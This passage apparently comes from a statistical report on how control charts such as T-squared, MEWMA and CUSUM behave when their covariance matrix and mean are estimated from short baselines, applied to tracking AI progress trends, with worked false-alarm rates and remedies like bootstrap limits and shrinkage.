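Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, monitor whether a fitted prediction model still describes new data. For each new observation they calculate the score vector, which shows how a small change in each model parameter would alter the observation's likelihood. The scores average zero over the data used to fit the model. When the relation between inputs and outcome changes, their mean generally moves away from zero, which a MEWMA can detect.

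An earlier version of the method, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, set the limit from a second sample not used to fit the model. The share of statistics in that sample above the limit equaled the chosen false-alarm rate. For a rate of 0.001, this requires far more than 1,000 observations. Wu and Apley instead use the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the original one. This lets them fit the model to all the data and set a limit that accounts for error in the fit. In their comparisons, the bootstrap limit controlled the false-alarm rate much more accurately, especially with smaller samples.

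In *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM*, Maes, Neumann and Gertheiss (2026) monitored the vibration frequencies of a railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, with λ = 0.4 and a target of one false alarm in 500 days. An older method, which corrected only the mean frequency for temperature, used a limit of 14.6, which was calculated for independent, normal data. It raised 17 alarms in the baseline period of just under two years, 14 of them on days at or below 2 °C, and later missed the replacement of the bridge's rails.

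The new method also lets the variances and covariances change with temperature. Its limit of 23.91 came from a bootstrap that draws blocks of consecutive days, because the values were still slightly correlated from day to day. The method raised one alarm in the baseline period and signalled on the last day of the rail works. The two limits are for different inputs, so the bootstrap does not account for the whole difference between them.

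Even so, the new method raised eight alarms in the following year and a half, and five were probably false, when the target implied about one false alarm. The researchers set that limit using nearly two years of daily data, far more observations than any AI series offers.

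## How a covariance matrix estimated from few observations raises false alarms

The limits in the previous sections, such as 10.6 for T-squared with two series, are for a known covariance matrix. Someone charting AI trends has to estimate the matrix, perhaps from ten or twenty residual vectors. With ten vectors and two series, the 10.6 limit, which is meant to raise false alarms in 0.5% of quarters, raises them in 5.4%.

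### How much the baseline has to supply

A covariance matrix for *p* series contains *p* variances and *p*(*p* − 1)/2 distinct covariances, so there are *p*(*p* + 1)/2 numbers to estimate. That is 3 numbers for two series and 55 for ten. The total grows roughly with the square of *p*, while each quarter adds only *p* new values.

T-squared needs a baseline of at least *p* + 1 vectors, because with fewer *S* has no inverse. For example, three vectors of three series always lie in a plane, so *S* has zero variance at right angles to that plane, and any new vector outside it would be infinitely far from normal. With only a few more than *p* + 1 vectors, the baseline usually still varies very little in some direction, and new vectors look much too far from normal in that direction.

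### Why the inverse is too large

*S* is correct on average, but T-squared uses its inverse, which is too large on average. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains that, for one series, an underestimate of the variance raises 1/*s*² by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimates average 1, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33.

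The same happens with a matrix. Write the estimate as *S* = Σ + *N*, where *N* is an error that averages zero. *Large Covariance Matrices* (2018) expands the inverse as

$$S^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma^{-1}N\Sigma^{-1}+\Sigma^{-1}N\Sigma^{-1}N\Sigma^{-1}-\dots$$

The second term averages zero because *N* averages zero. The third term contains the error twice, so positive and negative errors both increase it.

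For independent, normally distributed vectors the total effect has an exact form. If the baseline has *m* vectors,

$$E\left[S^{-1}\right]=\frac{m-1}{m-p-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

When observations are independent and normally distributed, the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix is too large on average. This inflates T-squared and raises false alarms if the control limit assumes the true matrix is known. With two series, the inverse is too large by an average factor of 1.5 for ten observations, 1.19 for twenty and 1.03 for a hundred. With ten series and twenty observations, the factor is 2.4.

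Cosmologists know this bias well because they often estimate a covariance matrix from a limited number of simulations, then use its inverse to calculate how precisely their data determine a model's parameters. An inverse that is too large makes the results look too precise, hence the title of the paper *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*. The usual remedy is to multiply the inverse by (*m* − *p* − 2)/(*m* − 1). According to *Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology* (2012), this gives the only unbiased estimator of the inverse.

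This correction only partly solves the problem for a control chart. *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) distinguishes the systematic bias of the inverse from its noise, the scatter of individual estimates around their average. The noise remains after the correction. With ten vectors and two series, the correction has the same effect as raising the limit from 10.6 to 15.9, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 2.2%, still more than four times the intended 0.5%.

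### Directions with too little variation

The noise is harmful because the inverse gives most weight to the directions in which the baseline varied least. Suppose the index and the horizon both have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.7, but the baseline gives an estimate of 0.9. The two matrices differ only in their covariances:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.7\\0.7&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

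Their inverses differ much more:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.96&-1.37\\-1.37&1.96\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26&-4.74\\-4.74&5.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

To see what this does to the chart, split T-squared into a part for the sum of the two standardised residuals and a part for their difference:

$$T^2=\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{2(1+r)}+\frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{2(1-r)}.$$

Changing *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the weight of the sum by about a tenth but triples the weight of the difference. In a quarter with residuals of +0.8 and −0.8, T-squared is 4.3 with the true *r* of 0.7, which is too low to raise an alarm, but 12.8 with the estimated *r* of 0.9, which raises one.

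With this matrix, the chart raises an alarm in 7.6% of ordinary quarters. If the correlation estimated from the baseline had been 0.5 instead of 0.9, the rate would be 0.35%. The two estimates average 0.7, the true correlation, but the two rates average almost 4%, eight times the intended rate.

If the true correlation is 0.7, about 6% of baselines of ten vectors would give an estimate of 0.9 or more, so such an estimate is not extreme.

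Most false alarms on the chart with the estimate of 0.9 come from quarters in which the two residuals differ widely. An error in *S* causes these alarms, but someone who saw the index above trend and the horizon below it might reasonably conclude that benchmark scores had diverged from performance on long tasks.

*Estimation of covariance matrices based on hierarchical inverse-Wishart priors* (2011) notes that the distortion is strongest when the number of series is close to the number of observations, especially if the series are nearly unrelated. Even for two unrelated series, a baseline of ten observations typically gives an estimated correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative. A chart that uses this estimate gives one direction 1.5 times its proper weight and the other 0.75 times.

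### The exact false-alarm rate

For a new vector, an exact formula combines the bias, the noise and the error in the estimated mean. If nothing has changed,

$$T^2=\frac{(m+1)(m-1)}{m}\cdot\frac{U}{V}.$$

*U* measures how far the new vector lies from the baseline mean, scaled by the true covariance matrix, and has a chi-square distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. *V* measures how much the baseline varied in the direction of the new vector. It is independent of *U* and has a chi-square distribution with *m* − *p* degrees of freedom. If the baseline varied little in that direction, *V* is small and T-squared is large. Each additional series removes one degree of freedom from *V*, which makes very small values more likely.

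Dividing *U* and *V* by their degrees of freedom gives an F distribution, and the formula becomes

$$T^2=\frac{p(m+1)(m-1)}{m(m-p)}\,F_{p,\,m-p}.$$

The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* uses this distribution to set the limit for monitoring individual vectors.

With two series, the false-alarm rate for any limit *h* has a short formula. An alarm occurs when *U* exceeds *xV*, where *x* = *hm*/(*m*² − 1). For a given *V*, this has probability e^(−*xV*/2), because *U* has two degrees of freedom. Averaging over the chi-square distribution of *V* gives

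$$P(T^2>h)=\left[1+\frac{hm}{m^2-1}\right]^{-(m-2)/2}.$$

As *m* grows, this approaches e^(−*h*/2), the rate for a known covariance matrix. The next table gives the true false-alarm rates of charts that use the chi-square limit for a nominal rate of 0.5%. The columns for other numbers of series use the same F distribution.

| Baseline vectors | 1 series | 2 series | 3 series | 4 series | 10 series |
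|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 17.9% | no chart possible |
| 20 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.72% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The excess grows quickly with the number of series. With ten series and twenty vectors, T-squared averages 24.9 in ordinary quarters, just below the limit of 25.2.

For the three AI series, two years of quarterly data would provide eight vectors, and the false-alarm rate would be about 15%. Epoch's list of thirteen record scores would provide thirteen vectors if every model on it also had a compute figure and a task horizon, but that would lower the rate only to 6.5%. For two series, 50 vectors keep the rate to about twice its nominal value. Keeping it within 10% of that value takes about 400 vectors, or a century of quarterly data.

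These rates do not depend on how strongly the series are correlated. Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon (2005), in *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated*, proved that when the mean has not changed, the run length has the same distribution for any true mean and covariance matrix. A user can therefore work out how badly a short baseline will affect the chart without knowing the correlations. After a change in the mean, the run length distribution depends on the shift only through its statistical distance, the square root of the noncentrality.

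### Why the baseline looks calm

Checking the limit by calculating T-squared for the baseline vectors themselves is misleading, because an unusual vector in the baseline affects the mean and covariance matrix used to judge it.

A single series shows how strong this effect is. Suppose nine of ten baseline values are zero and the tenth is *a*. The mean is 0.1*a*, so the tenth value deviates from it by 0.9*a*. The variance is 0.1*a*², which gives

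$$T^2=\frac{(0.9a)^2}{0.1a^2}=8.1 ,$$

whether *a* is 2 or 2 million. An extreme value increases the variance so much that it can never look more extreme than this.

T-squared for a vector in a baseline of *m* vectors cannot exceed (*m* − 1)²/*m*, regardless of the number of series, *p*. It is distributed as that maximum multiplied by a beta variable with parameters *p*/2 and (*m* − *p* − 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. With ten vectors the maximum is 8.1, so no baseline vector can exceed the two-series limit of 10.6. An alarm is possible only with at least 13 baseline vectors for two series, or at least 15 for three series, where the limit is 12.84.

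The table compares how often baseline vectors and new vectors exceed 10.6 for two series when nothing has changed.

| Baseline vectors | Vector inside the baseline | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.28% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.39% | 0.72% |

With ten vectors in the baseline, T-squared averages 1.8 for those vectors and 3.3 for new ones. A chart that plots both together would therefore tend to show higher values after the baseline, even if progress had continued on trend. If the baseline ended in 2025, the analyst could easily mistake the difference for a change in AI progress in 2026.

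A separate limit for the baseline avoids this comparison. For ten vectors and two series, the beta distribution gives a limit of 6.3 at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per vector. SAS's documentation, also titled *Multivariate Control Charts*, recommends a beta limit when the chart plots the same individual measurements used to estimate the mean and covariance matrix.

### Two analysts, two charts

The 5.4% in the tables is an average over all the baselines that a stable process could produce. An analyst has only one baseline, and the chart built from it has its own conditional false-alarm rate. If one analyst's baseline gives the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example and another's gives 0.5, their false-alarm rates are 7.6% and 0.35%, or one false alarm every 13 quarters on average for the first and every 287 for the second. Neither analyst can tell from the estimate alone whether their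 chart's false-alarm rate is high or low.

Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, proved for a more general multivariate chart that, once the baseline is fixed, the run length follows the geometric distribution from the first section, with the conditional rate in place of α. They also warn that baselines of 28 and 30 observations, as in their examples, can give average run lengths noticeably different from the target.

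A chart of one series shows how large the differences can be. Suppose a user estimates the series' standard deviation from ten observations and sets limits at ±2.81 estimated standard deviations. The next table leaves out the error in the mean to keep the calculation simple. Its first column gives the share of baselines whose estimate would be at or below that row's estimate.

| Share of baselines | Estimated/true standard deviation | Conditional false-alarm rate | ARL in quarters |
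|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 5.6% | 18 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.69% | 145 |
| 75% | 1.12 | 0.16% | 630 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.03% | 3,000 |

Of these charts, 25% have an average run length (ARL) of 43 quarters or less, and 10% have an ARL of about 3,000 quarters or more. The mean ARL over all baselines is above 100,000 quarters, mostly because of baselines that would occur less than once in a million times and set limits so wide that a false alarm almost never happens. About 24% of all charts give a false alarm within the first five years, compared with under 10% of charts with a known standard deviation.

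### When a good average is misleading

Published ARLs for charts with estimated parameters are hard to interpret. Chen, Yang and Yao (2016) proved in *On the T2 control chart with estimated parameters* that limits from the F distribution, which keep the average false-alarm rate at exactly α, always give an average ARL longer than 1/α.

The T-squared values in successive quarters are not independent, because they all use the same estimated mean and covariance matrix. Errors in those estimates can make the chart either too sensitive or too insensitive in every quarter. The ARL of a particular chart is the reciprocal of its false-alarm rate, and an average of reciprocals is larger than the reciprocal of the average, which is also why *S*⁻¹ is too large. For the two analysts above, the ARLs of 13 and 287 quarters average 150, while the reciprocal of their average false-alarm rate is 25.

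With a short baseline, the gap can be infinite. For one series and ten observations, limits of ±3.69 estimated standard deviations keep the average false-alarm rate at 0.5%, ignoring the error in the mean. But rare baselines produce extremely wide limits, which make the average ARL infinite.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the F limit is too high for a user who wants an average ARL of 200. A lower limit would bring the average down to 200, and the chart would detect real changes sooner. Champ and colleagues had earlier calculated such corrected limits by simulation. Their tables cover two to ten series and baselines of 30 to 100 samples, each with 3 to 15 observations. The smallest baseline has 90 observations, which is more than 22 years of quarterly AI data, and the tables don't cover samples of one observation each.

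Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S2 control chart false alarm behavior*, argues that correcting the average ARL makes the problem worse. He studied an EWMA chart for the variance of one series. When the chart signals only increases and the baseline has 10 samples, about one run in ten lasts more than 100,000 readings, although the design target is 500. These long runs raise the average, so bringing it back down to the target requires a lower limit, which makes early false alarms more common.

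In the one-series example with ten observations, the user would have to narrow the limits from ±2.81 to about ±2.26 to reduce the average ARL to 200 quarters. The average false-alarm rate would then be 5% instead of the intended 0.5%, and half of all charts would have an ARL of about 34 quarters or less.

A chart calibrated in this way also appears to detect changes faster when its baseline is shorter. Knoth cites results for a 20% increase in the standard deviation, with the average ARL set to 370 in every case. The average delay was 13.1 readings with 10 baseline samples, 18.9 with 40, and 22.6 with a known variance. The chart with 10 samples is faster only because its control limit is lower, so it raises alarms more easily, including false ones. Its shorter delay is therefore not a reason to collect less baseline data.

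Knoth's objection is the stronger one for AI trends, because someone who monitors them has a single baseline and may publish or act on the first alarm. The average ARL across hypothetical analysts doesn't protect that person from an early false alarm, and the rare charts that run for 100,000 quarters without an alarm don't make up for one. The chance of a false alarm over the next few years is more useful to know. In manufacturing, too, users tend to forget that the limits are uncertain. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, note that later decisions often treat uncertain measurement information as if it were fixed.

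### Why a long memory makes it worse

MEWMA and MCUSUM are sensitive to small lasting shifts, and an error in the estimated baseline mean looks exactly like such a shift. If the estimate is too low, every later residual vector is too high by the same amount. Averaging over many quarters removes most of the ordinary scatter but none of this error.

When the mean of *p* series is estimated from *m* vectors, its squared distance from the true mean is *p*/*m* on average. For two series and ten vectors that is 0.2, which corresponds to a shift of length 0.45. Based on the delays for a real shift of this length, an error of this size in the mean would shorten the average time to a false alarm from 200 quarters to about 33 with the MEWMA (λ = 0.1), 36 with Crosier's vector chart (*k* = 0.5) and 126 with T-squared, assuming a perfect covariance matrix.

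After the MEWMA has run for a while, an error in the mean raises the average of its statistic by

$$\frac{p}{m}\cdot\frac{2-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

For two series and ten baseline vectors, this is 0.2 when λ = 1 (the T-squared chart) and 3.8 when λ = 0.1. Halving λ to 0.05 raises it to 7.8, so a user would need about twice as many baseline vectors to keep it at 3.8.

Errors in the variance affect charts with memory in much the same way as other charts. The next table compares two charts of a single series, both of which signal only increases. One tests each quarter separately against a limit of 2.58 standard deviations, and the other is Page's cumulative chart with *k* = 0.5 and a limit of 3.5. The average run lengths (ARLs) for Page's chart come from Siegmund's approximation.

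| Error in the baseline estimate | ARL, single quarters | ARL, Page's chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | about 200 |
| Standard deviation 20% too low | 51 | about 62 |
| Mean too low by 0.32 standard deviations | 84 | about 42 |
| Mean too high by 0.32 standard deviations | 520 | about 1,500 |

The mean of ten observations has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations. If the estimated mean is too low by this amount, each quarter's residual is 0.32 too high on average, and Page's allowance of 0.5 removes only a little more than that. The running total then drifts back towards zero very slowly, so ordinary scatter can push it over the limit. If the estimated mean is too high, the total returns to zero much faster than intended, and the chart becomes slow to detect a real acceleration.

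When a chart responds to shifts in every direction, an error in the estimated mean, in any direction, adds to the distance and shortens the time to a false alarm. Only errors in *S*, such as overestimated variances, can lengthen that time.

For AI series, the estimated mean is the trend line, and its error can also grow over time. This makes the memory charts even more vulnerable, as described in the section on uncertain trend lines.

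### What simulations of memory charts found

Researchers first examined the problem for charts of a single series. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (2001) found that estimating the parameters can make false alarms substantially more frequent and still reduce the chart's sensitivity to real changes. Both can happen because an estimation error can move the limit closer or further away, depending on the error's direction.

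Champ and Jones-Farmer (2007), in *Properties of Multivariate Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, extended the analysis to T-squared, the MEWMA and several MCUSUM charts. They proved for most of these charts that, as long as the covariance matrix does not change, the statistical distance of the shift is the only property of the series that affects the run length, just as when the user knows the parameters.

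MEWMA simulations in *The Performance of the MEWMA Control Chart when Parameters are Estimated* (Mahmoud and Maravelakis, 2010) showed that a smaller weight λ requires a larger baseline, as the formula above suggests. In some settings, the chart needed more than 2,500 baseline samples to perform as intended. Collecting that many at one sample a quarter would take over 600 years. The shortage of AI data is therefore most serious for the small weights that make the MEWMA attractive for detecting a slight acceleration.

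Mahmoud and Maravelakis later studied Crosier's vector chart and Pignatiello and Runger's MC1 in *The performance of multivariate CUSUM control charts with estimated parameters* (2013). Both charts performed significantly worse, whether or not the process had changed, when they combined estimated parameters with control limits meant for known parameters. The deterioration was greatest with few baseline samples, which is also when MC1 has its advantage over Crosier's chart. *Shrinkage estimates of covariance matrices* (2018) likewise found that estimation affects MCUSUM charts of individual observations unless the baseline is large.

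These comparisons of average run lengths (ARLs) do not show how much one user's chart can differ from another's, so Saleh and Mahmoud (2017), in *Accounting for phase I sampling variability*, simulated how the MEWMA's ARL without a change varies from one baseline to the next. With estimated parameters, almost the whole distribution of ARLs could lie below the intended value, so nearly every user would get false alarms too often. On the one-series chart of single quarters, by contrast, some users get far too many false alarms and others almost none. An error in the mean can only shorten the MEWMA's run length, which helps to explain the difference. Larger baselines did not fully remove the excess false alarms in the simulations.

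## Ways to control false alarms when the baseline is short

The T-squared limit of 10.6 for two series assumes a known covariance matrix, so the obvious remedy is to raise it. The F distribution that gave the true false-alarm rates also gives the correct limit. For two series, a false-alarm rate of α and a baseline of *m* vectors, the limit is

$$h=\frac{m^2-1}{m}\left(\alpha^{-2/(m-2)}-1\right).$$

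If the residuals are normal and independent from quarter to quarter, this limit makes the average false-alarm rate exactly α, but detection is slower. The last column of the table gives the chance of an alarm in any one quarter after the index and the horizon both rise permanently by 2.8 standard deviations, which is a shift of length 3 if their correlation is 0.7. This chance is averaged over all possible baselines.

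| Baseline vectors | Limit, two series | Limit, three series | Chance of an alarm, two series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.3 | 46.2 | 16% |
| 20 | 16.0 | 21.7 | 29% |
| 50 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 39% |
| Known matrix | 10.6 | 12.8 | 46% |

With ten vectors, the chart is about a third as likely to detect this large shift in a given quarter as it would be with a known matrix. For a joint rise of one standard deviation, the chance of detection falls from 2.8% to 1.5%, only three times the false-alarm rate.

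The exact limit gives the intended false alarm rate only on average over all possible baselines. On the previous section's one-series chart, with a baseline of ten observations and limits of ±3.69, a tenth of baselines underestimate the standard deviation so badly that the false alarm rate is at least 1.2%, which means at least one false alarm every 83 quarters on average instead of one every 200.

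### A guarantee for most charts

A user can instead choose a limit that gives an individual chart a specified probability, such as 90%, of having at least a minimum ARL when there is no change. *Nonparametric control of the conditional performance in statistical process monitoring* calls this the exceedance probability criterion.

For the one-series chart, if we again ignore the error in the mean, we can calculate limits that give 90% of charts an ARL of at least 200 quarters. With ten baseline observations, a tenth of baselines give an estimated standard deviation below 0.68 times the true one. To keep the limits at least 2.81 true standard deviations from the mean for the other 90%, the user sets them at 2.81/0.68, or ±4.12 estimated standard deviations. The limits are ±3.58 with 20 observations and ±3.24 with 50.

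This protection makes shifts harder to detect when the baseline is very short. On the median chart with ten observations, the ARL without a change is about 14,000 quarters. The chance of detecting a shift of three standard deviations in a given quarter is 17%, compared with 29% at the exact limit of ±3.69 and 58% when the standard deviation is known. With the guaranteed limit, that chance rises to 30% for 20 observations and 41% for 50.

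*Guaranteed In-Control Performance for the Shewhart X and X Control Charts* derives such corrections in closed form and notes that a guarantee generally makes real changes harder to detect. It suggests adjusting the minimum ARL and the probability of meeting it to balance protection against false alarms with detection of real changes. If the user of the ten-observation chart accepts an ARL of at least 100 quarters on 80% of charts, the limits narrow to ±3.33 and the median chart detects the same shift 42% of the time.

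Charts with memory have no such simple formula. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give a general method that works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution, such as the normal, to the real baseline.
2. Draw an artificial baseline of the same length from it, and estimate the chart's mean and standard deviation from that.
3. Calculate the limit that would reach the target ARL if the artificial estimates were correct, and the limit that really reaches it under the distribution from step 1. The gap between them is the error due to estimation.
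4. Repeat this many times, and raise the real limit by enough to cover the gap in 90% of the repetitions.

They tested the method on Page's cumulative chart with a target ARL of 100 readings. Without the adjustment, only about half of the charts reached the target, and with 50 past observations more than 20% had an ARL below 50. With the adjustment, 90% reached the target, and real shifts took only slightly longer to detect. That is encouraging for a baseline of 50, but they did not test baselines of 10 or 20.

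The user can also draw the artificial baselines from the observations themselves instead of from a fitted distribution. For strongly skewed data, this resampling did well, particularly with 500 observations, while the version that assumed a normal distribution did not meet its guarantee. But ten residuals contain almost no information about rare extremes, and a baseline resampled from them can never contain a value larger than the largest of the ten. Gandy and Kvaløy mainly recommend the fitted distribution for charts of single readings, which depend on those extremes.

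For several normal series, the user does not need the fitted covariance matrix, because of Champ and Jones-Farmer's result on run lengths. To set a MEWMA limit for ten baseline vectors, the user can simulate thousands of baselines of ten uncorrelated standard normal vectors, find the ARL of each resulting chart, and raise the limit until 90% of the charts reach the target. The limit also applies to series that are correlated with each other. *Guaranteed conditional ARL performance in the presence of autocorrelation*, a 2018 paper, extends the approach to a single series whose successive values are related.

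The nested bootstrap of Wu and Apley controls the average false-alarm rate at each point in time, so an individual chart's rate can still be much higher than the target. The outer loop resamples the training data and refits the model. The inner loop simulates future data by drawing from the observations that the outer loop left out, about 37% of the total. Because this leftover sample is small, its mean has some error, which makes the simulated MEWMA vary too much. Wu and Apley derived a factor to correct for this excess variation.

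The method suits baselines with thousands of observations but offers little when there are only ten. In the first test, with 2,000 observations and a weight of 0.01, the correction reduces the simulated variance by a long-run factor of about 1.25. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target of 0.001, whereas it exceeded 0.06 with the older limit. With ten vectors and a weight of 0.1, the same formula gives a factor of 2.8, and the inner loop would usually have only three or four vectors to draw from.

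An ARL of 200 quarters is also an awkward target for a chart that someone may use for only five years. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (Tran, 2026) makes this point about short production runs and uses an average run length that stops counting at the end of the run. Gandy and Kvaløy's method can also guarantee a maximum chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, such as 10% over the next 20 quarters for AI trends. A shorter monitoring period still requires a baseline, and Tran's chart needed at least 100 baseline samples to keep its run length within about 1% of the intended value.

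### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Higher limits leave the errors in *S* untouched. Shrinkage tries to reduce them by mixing *S* with a simpler matrix:

$$S_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\eta)\,S+\eta\,\nu I .$$

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ν is usually the average of the estimated variances. The weight η lies between 0 and 1. Cabana and Lillo explain in *Robust Multivariate Control Chart based on Shrinkage for Individual Observations* that the simple matrix is usually biased but varies less from one baseline to the next, so some mixture of the two has a smaller expected error than *S* alone.

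With standardised residuals and η = 0.2, the correlation estimate from the earlier baseline shrinks from 0.9 to 0.72, close to the true value of 0.7. The chart's false-alarm rate at a limit of 10.6 falls from 7.6% to 0.6%. For the analyst whose baseline gave a correlation of 0.5, the estimate shrinks to 0.4, and the false-alarm rate rises only from 0.35% to 0.43%.

The weight of 0.2 suits this example unusually well, but in practice the user has to estimate it from the same few vectors. Too much shrinkage makes the series look nearly unrelated, so the chart can no longer detect when they diverge. The effect of shrinkage also depends on the units. In the invented data from the first section, the variances were 2.5 for the index in points and 0.14 for the horizon in doublings. Shrinking that matrix by 20% without standardising would raise the horizon's variance to 0.38 and leave the chart almost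 unable to detect ordinary horizon shifts.

Shrinkage of this kind also can't correct a baseline in which every series happened to vary less than usual. It leaves the sum of the estimated variances unchanged, so if the estimates for two series are both half their true values, their average is still half the true average after shrinkage.

Results for shrinkage are mixed. In *To shrink or not to shrink*, Shepherd, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2018) simulated the T-squared chart with a shrunken matrix to see whether shrinkage makes ARLs vary less between baselines and whether it prevents false alarms that come only from the relation between the series. They found small benefits in fairly specific circumstances and concluded that these may not justify the more advanced technique. *Shrinkage estimates of covariance matrices*, also from 2018, reports that when the baseline was small, MCUSUM charts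 with a shrinkage estimate had better run lengths than the other methods tested.

The two studies used different charts, so both may be right. For T-squared charts of AI trends, the less favourable result for shrinkage seems the better guide. Researchers have mostly studied shrinkage for data with many series, where *S* contains dozens of poorly estimated covariances. A chart of two or three AI series has only one or three covariances to estimate, respectively. Shrinking *S* also requires simulating a new control limit, because the exact one no longer applies.

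### Estimating fewer numbers

A more direct way to reduce the error is to estimate fewer numbers. With three series, the user could assume that every pair has the same correlation, which cuts the numbers in the covariance matrix from six to four. If the pairs actually differ, the chart will give the wrong weight to gaps between series. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8 between the index and the horizon but 0.3 between each of them and compute, the common value would be about 0.47. A gap between the index and the horizon would then get less than 40% of the weight it should, and a gap between the index and compute would get about 30% too much.

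Another option is to use a diagonal covariance matrix, which sets every correlation to zero and makes T-squared the sum of the squared standardised residuals. If two series are unrelated, this lowers the false-alarm rate with ten baseline vectors from 5.4% to about 3.5% at the limit of 10.6. The gain is modest because the two variances must still be estimated from the short baseline. If the true correlation is 0.7, the rate is 1.4% instead of 0.5% even when the user knows both variances exactly, because the two series often move far from trend together. Raising the limit to 13.7 would bring the rate back to 0.5%, but the user has to know the correlation to find that limit.

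Dropping a series leaves fewer parameters to estimate from a short baseline. Without compute, the covariance matrix has three unknowns instead of six, and the exact limit with 20 baseline vectors falls from 21.7 to 16.0. The baseline may also become longer, because compute figures are scarce. However, the chart can no longer be used to distinguish better methods from larger training runs.

A weighted sum with weights fixed in advance requires the fewest estimates. It reduces each quarter to one number, so the user estimates only one mean and one variance from the baseline sums. That variance includes the effect of the correlations, so they don't need to be estimated separately. For example, one could convert the index residual into doublings, at the launch ratio of five points per doubling, and add the horizon residual. The limit below is exact only if the weights do not come from the baseline.

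For a one-sided chart, the exact limit is the corresponding quantile of Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by √(1 + 1/*m*) to allow for the error in the mean. The table compares the weighted sum with T-squared for the same shift of length 3, assuming the weights match the direction of the shift. All the charts have an average false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

| Baseline vectors | Limit for the sum, estimated standard deviations | Chance of an alarm, sum | Chance of an alarm, T-squared |
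|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.41 | 40% | 16% |
| 20 | 2.93 | 54% | 29% |
| 50 | 2.71 | 61% | 39% |
| Known variance or matrix | 2.58 | 66% | 46% |

Charting the sum with ten baseline vectors works about as well as T-squared with 50, but it is still poor at detecting changes in other directions (discussed in the section on combined and separate charts). Separate one-sided charts with *t* limits are a reasonable compromise for someone who doesn't want to choose a direction.

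### Charts that keep updating

Someone with ten baseline vectors today will have 14 in a year if nothing changes, and self-starting charts use the additional data as they arrive. Gandy and Kvaløy mention versions by Hawkins from 1987 and by Sullivan and Jones from 2002. For a single series, the chart compares each new value with the mean and standard deviation of all the earlier ones:

$$t_n=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{x_n-\bar x_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}} .$$

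If nothing has changed and the residuals are normal, this value has a *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. The chart converts it to the standard normal value with the same chance of being exceeded, so a result with a 1% chance becomes 2.33 whether there have been five observations or fifty. The converted values are independent, so the user can put them into an ordinary cumulative chart with its usual limit. The false-alarm rate is then correct almost from the first few observations. With several series, the F distribution for T-squared allows a similar conversion.

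A chart that treats every observation as normal has a weakness, because observations made after a change also enter its baseline. If a lasting rise of one standard deviation begins after *m* observations, the running mean gradually rises too. After *j* shifted observations, the next one lies on average only *m*/(*m* + *j*) standard deviations above the mean. With ten observations before the rise, this difference falls to half a standard deviation after ten quarters of shifted data.

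Updating the mean as data arrive can delay or prevent detection on Page's chart. With an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 3.5, and a fixed and correct baseline, a noise-free rise of one standard deviation pushes the running total past the limit in the eighth quarter. If the chart updates its mean, the total passes the limit in the ninth quarter when the rise begins after 50 observations, and in the twelfth when it begins after 20. When the rise begins after ten, the total reaches only about 2.2 and then declines. Scatter may still push it over the limit, but if the chart doesn't signal in the first few years, the updated mean will probably absorb the change. In this calculation only the mean adapts. On the real chart the standard deviation grows too, which weakens the signal further.

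A self-starting chart is therefore useful when the user expects several stable years before any change. People usually start monitoring AI trends because they suspect a change is near or has already begun, and the method works worst in those conditions.

### Changes hidden in the baseline

All these remedies assume that nothing changed during the baseline. If the level of the residuals shifted halfway through, the ordinary covariance matrix counts the shift as normal variation. *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic Based on the Successive Differences* cites Sullivan and Woodall's finding that a T-squared check of such a baseline can be less likely to raise an alarm than if no shift had occurred, and that the chance of an alarm falls further as the shift gets larger.

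The alternative is to estimate the covariance matrix from the differences between neighbouring vectors:

$$S_D=\frac{1}{2(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(\mathbf x_{i+1}-\mathbf x_i)(\mathbf x_{i+1}-\mathbf x_i)' .$$

The 2 is there because the difference of two independent vectors has twice the variance of one vector. A lasting shift affects only the difference between the vectors just before and just after it. For example, suppose one series has 20 baseline values with a variance of one, and rises by three standard deviations after the tenth value. On average, the ordinary variance is about 3.4, while the estimate from successive differences is about 1.24.

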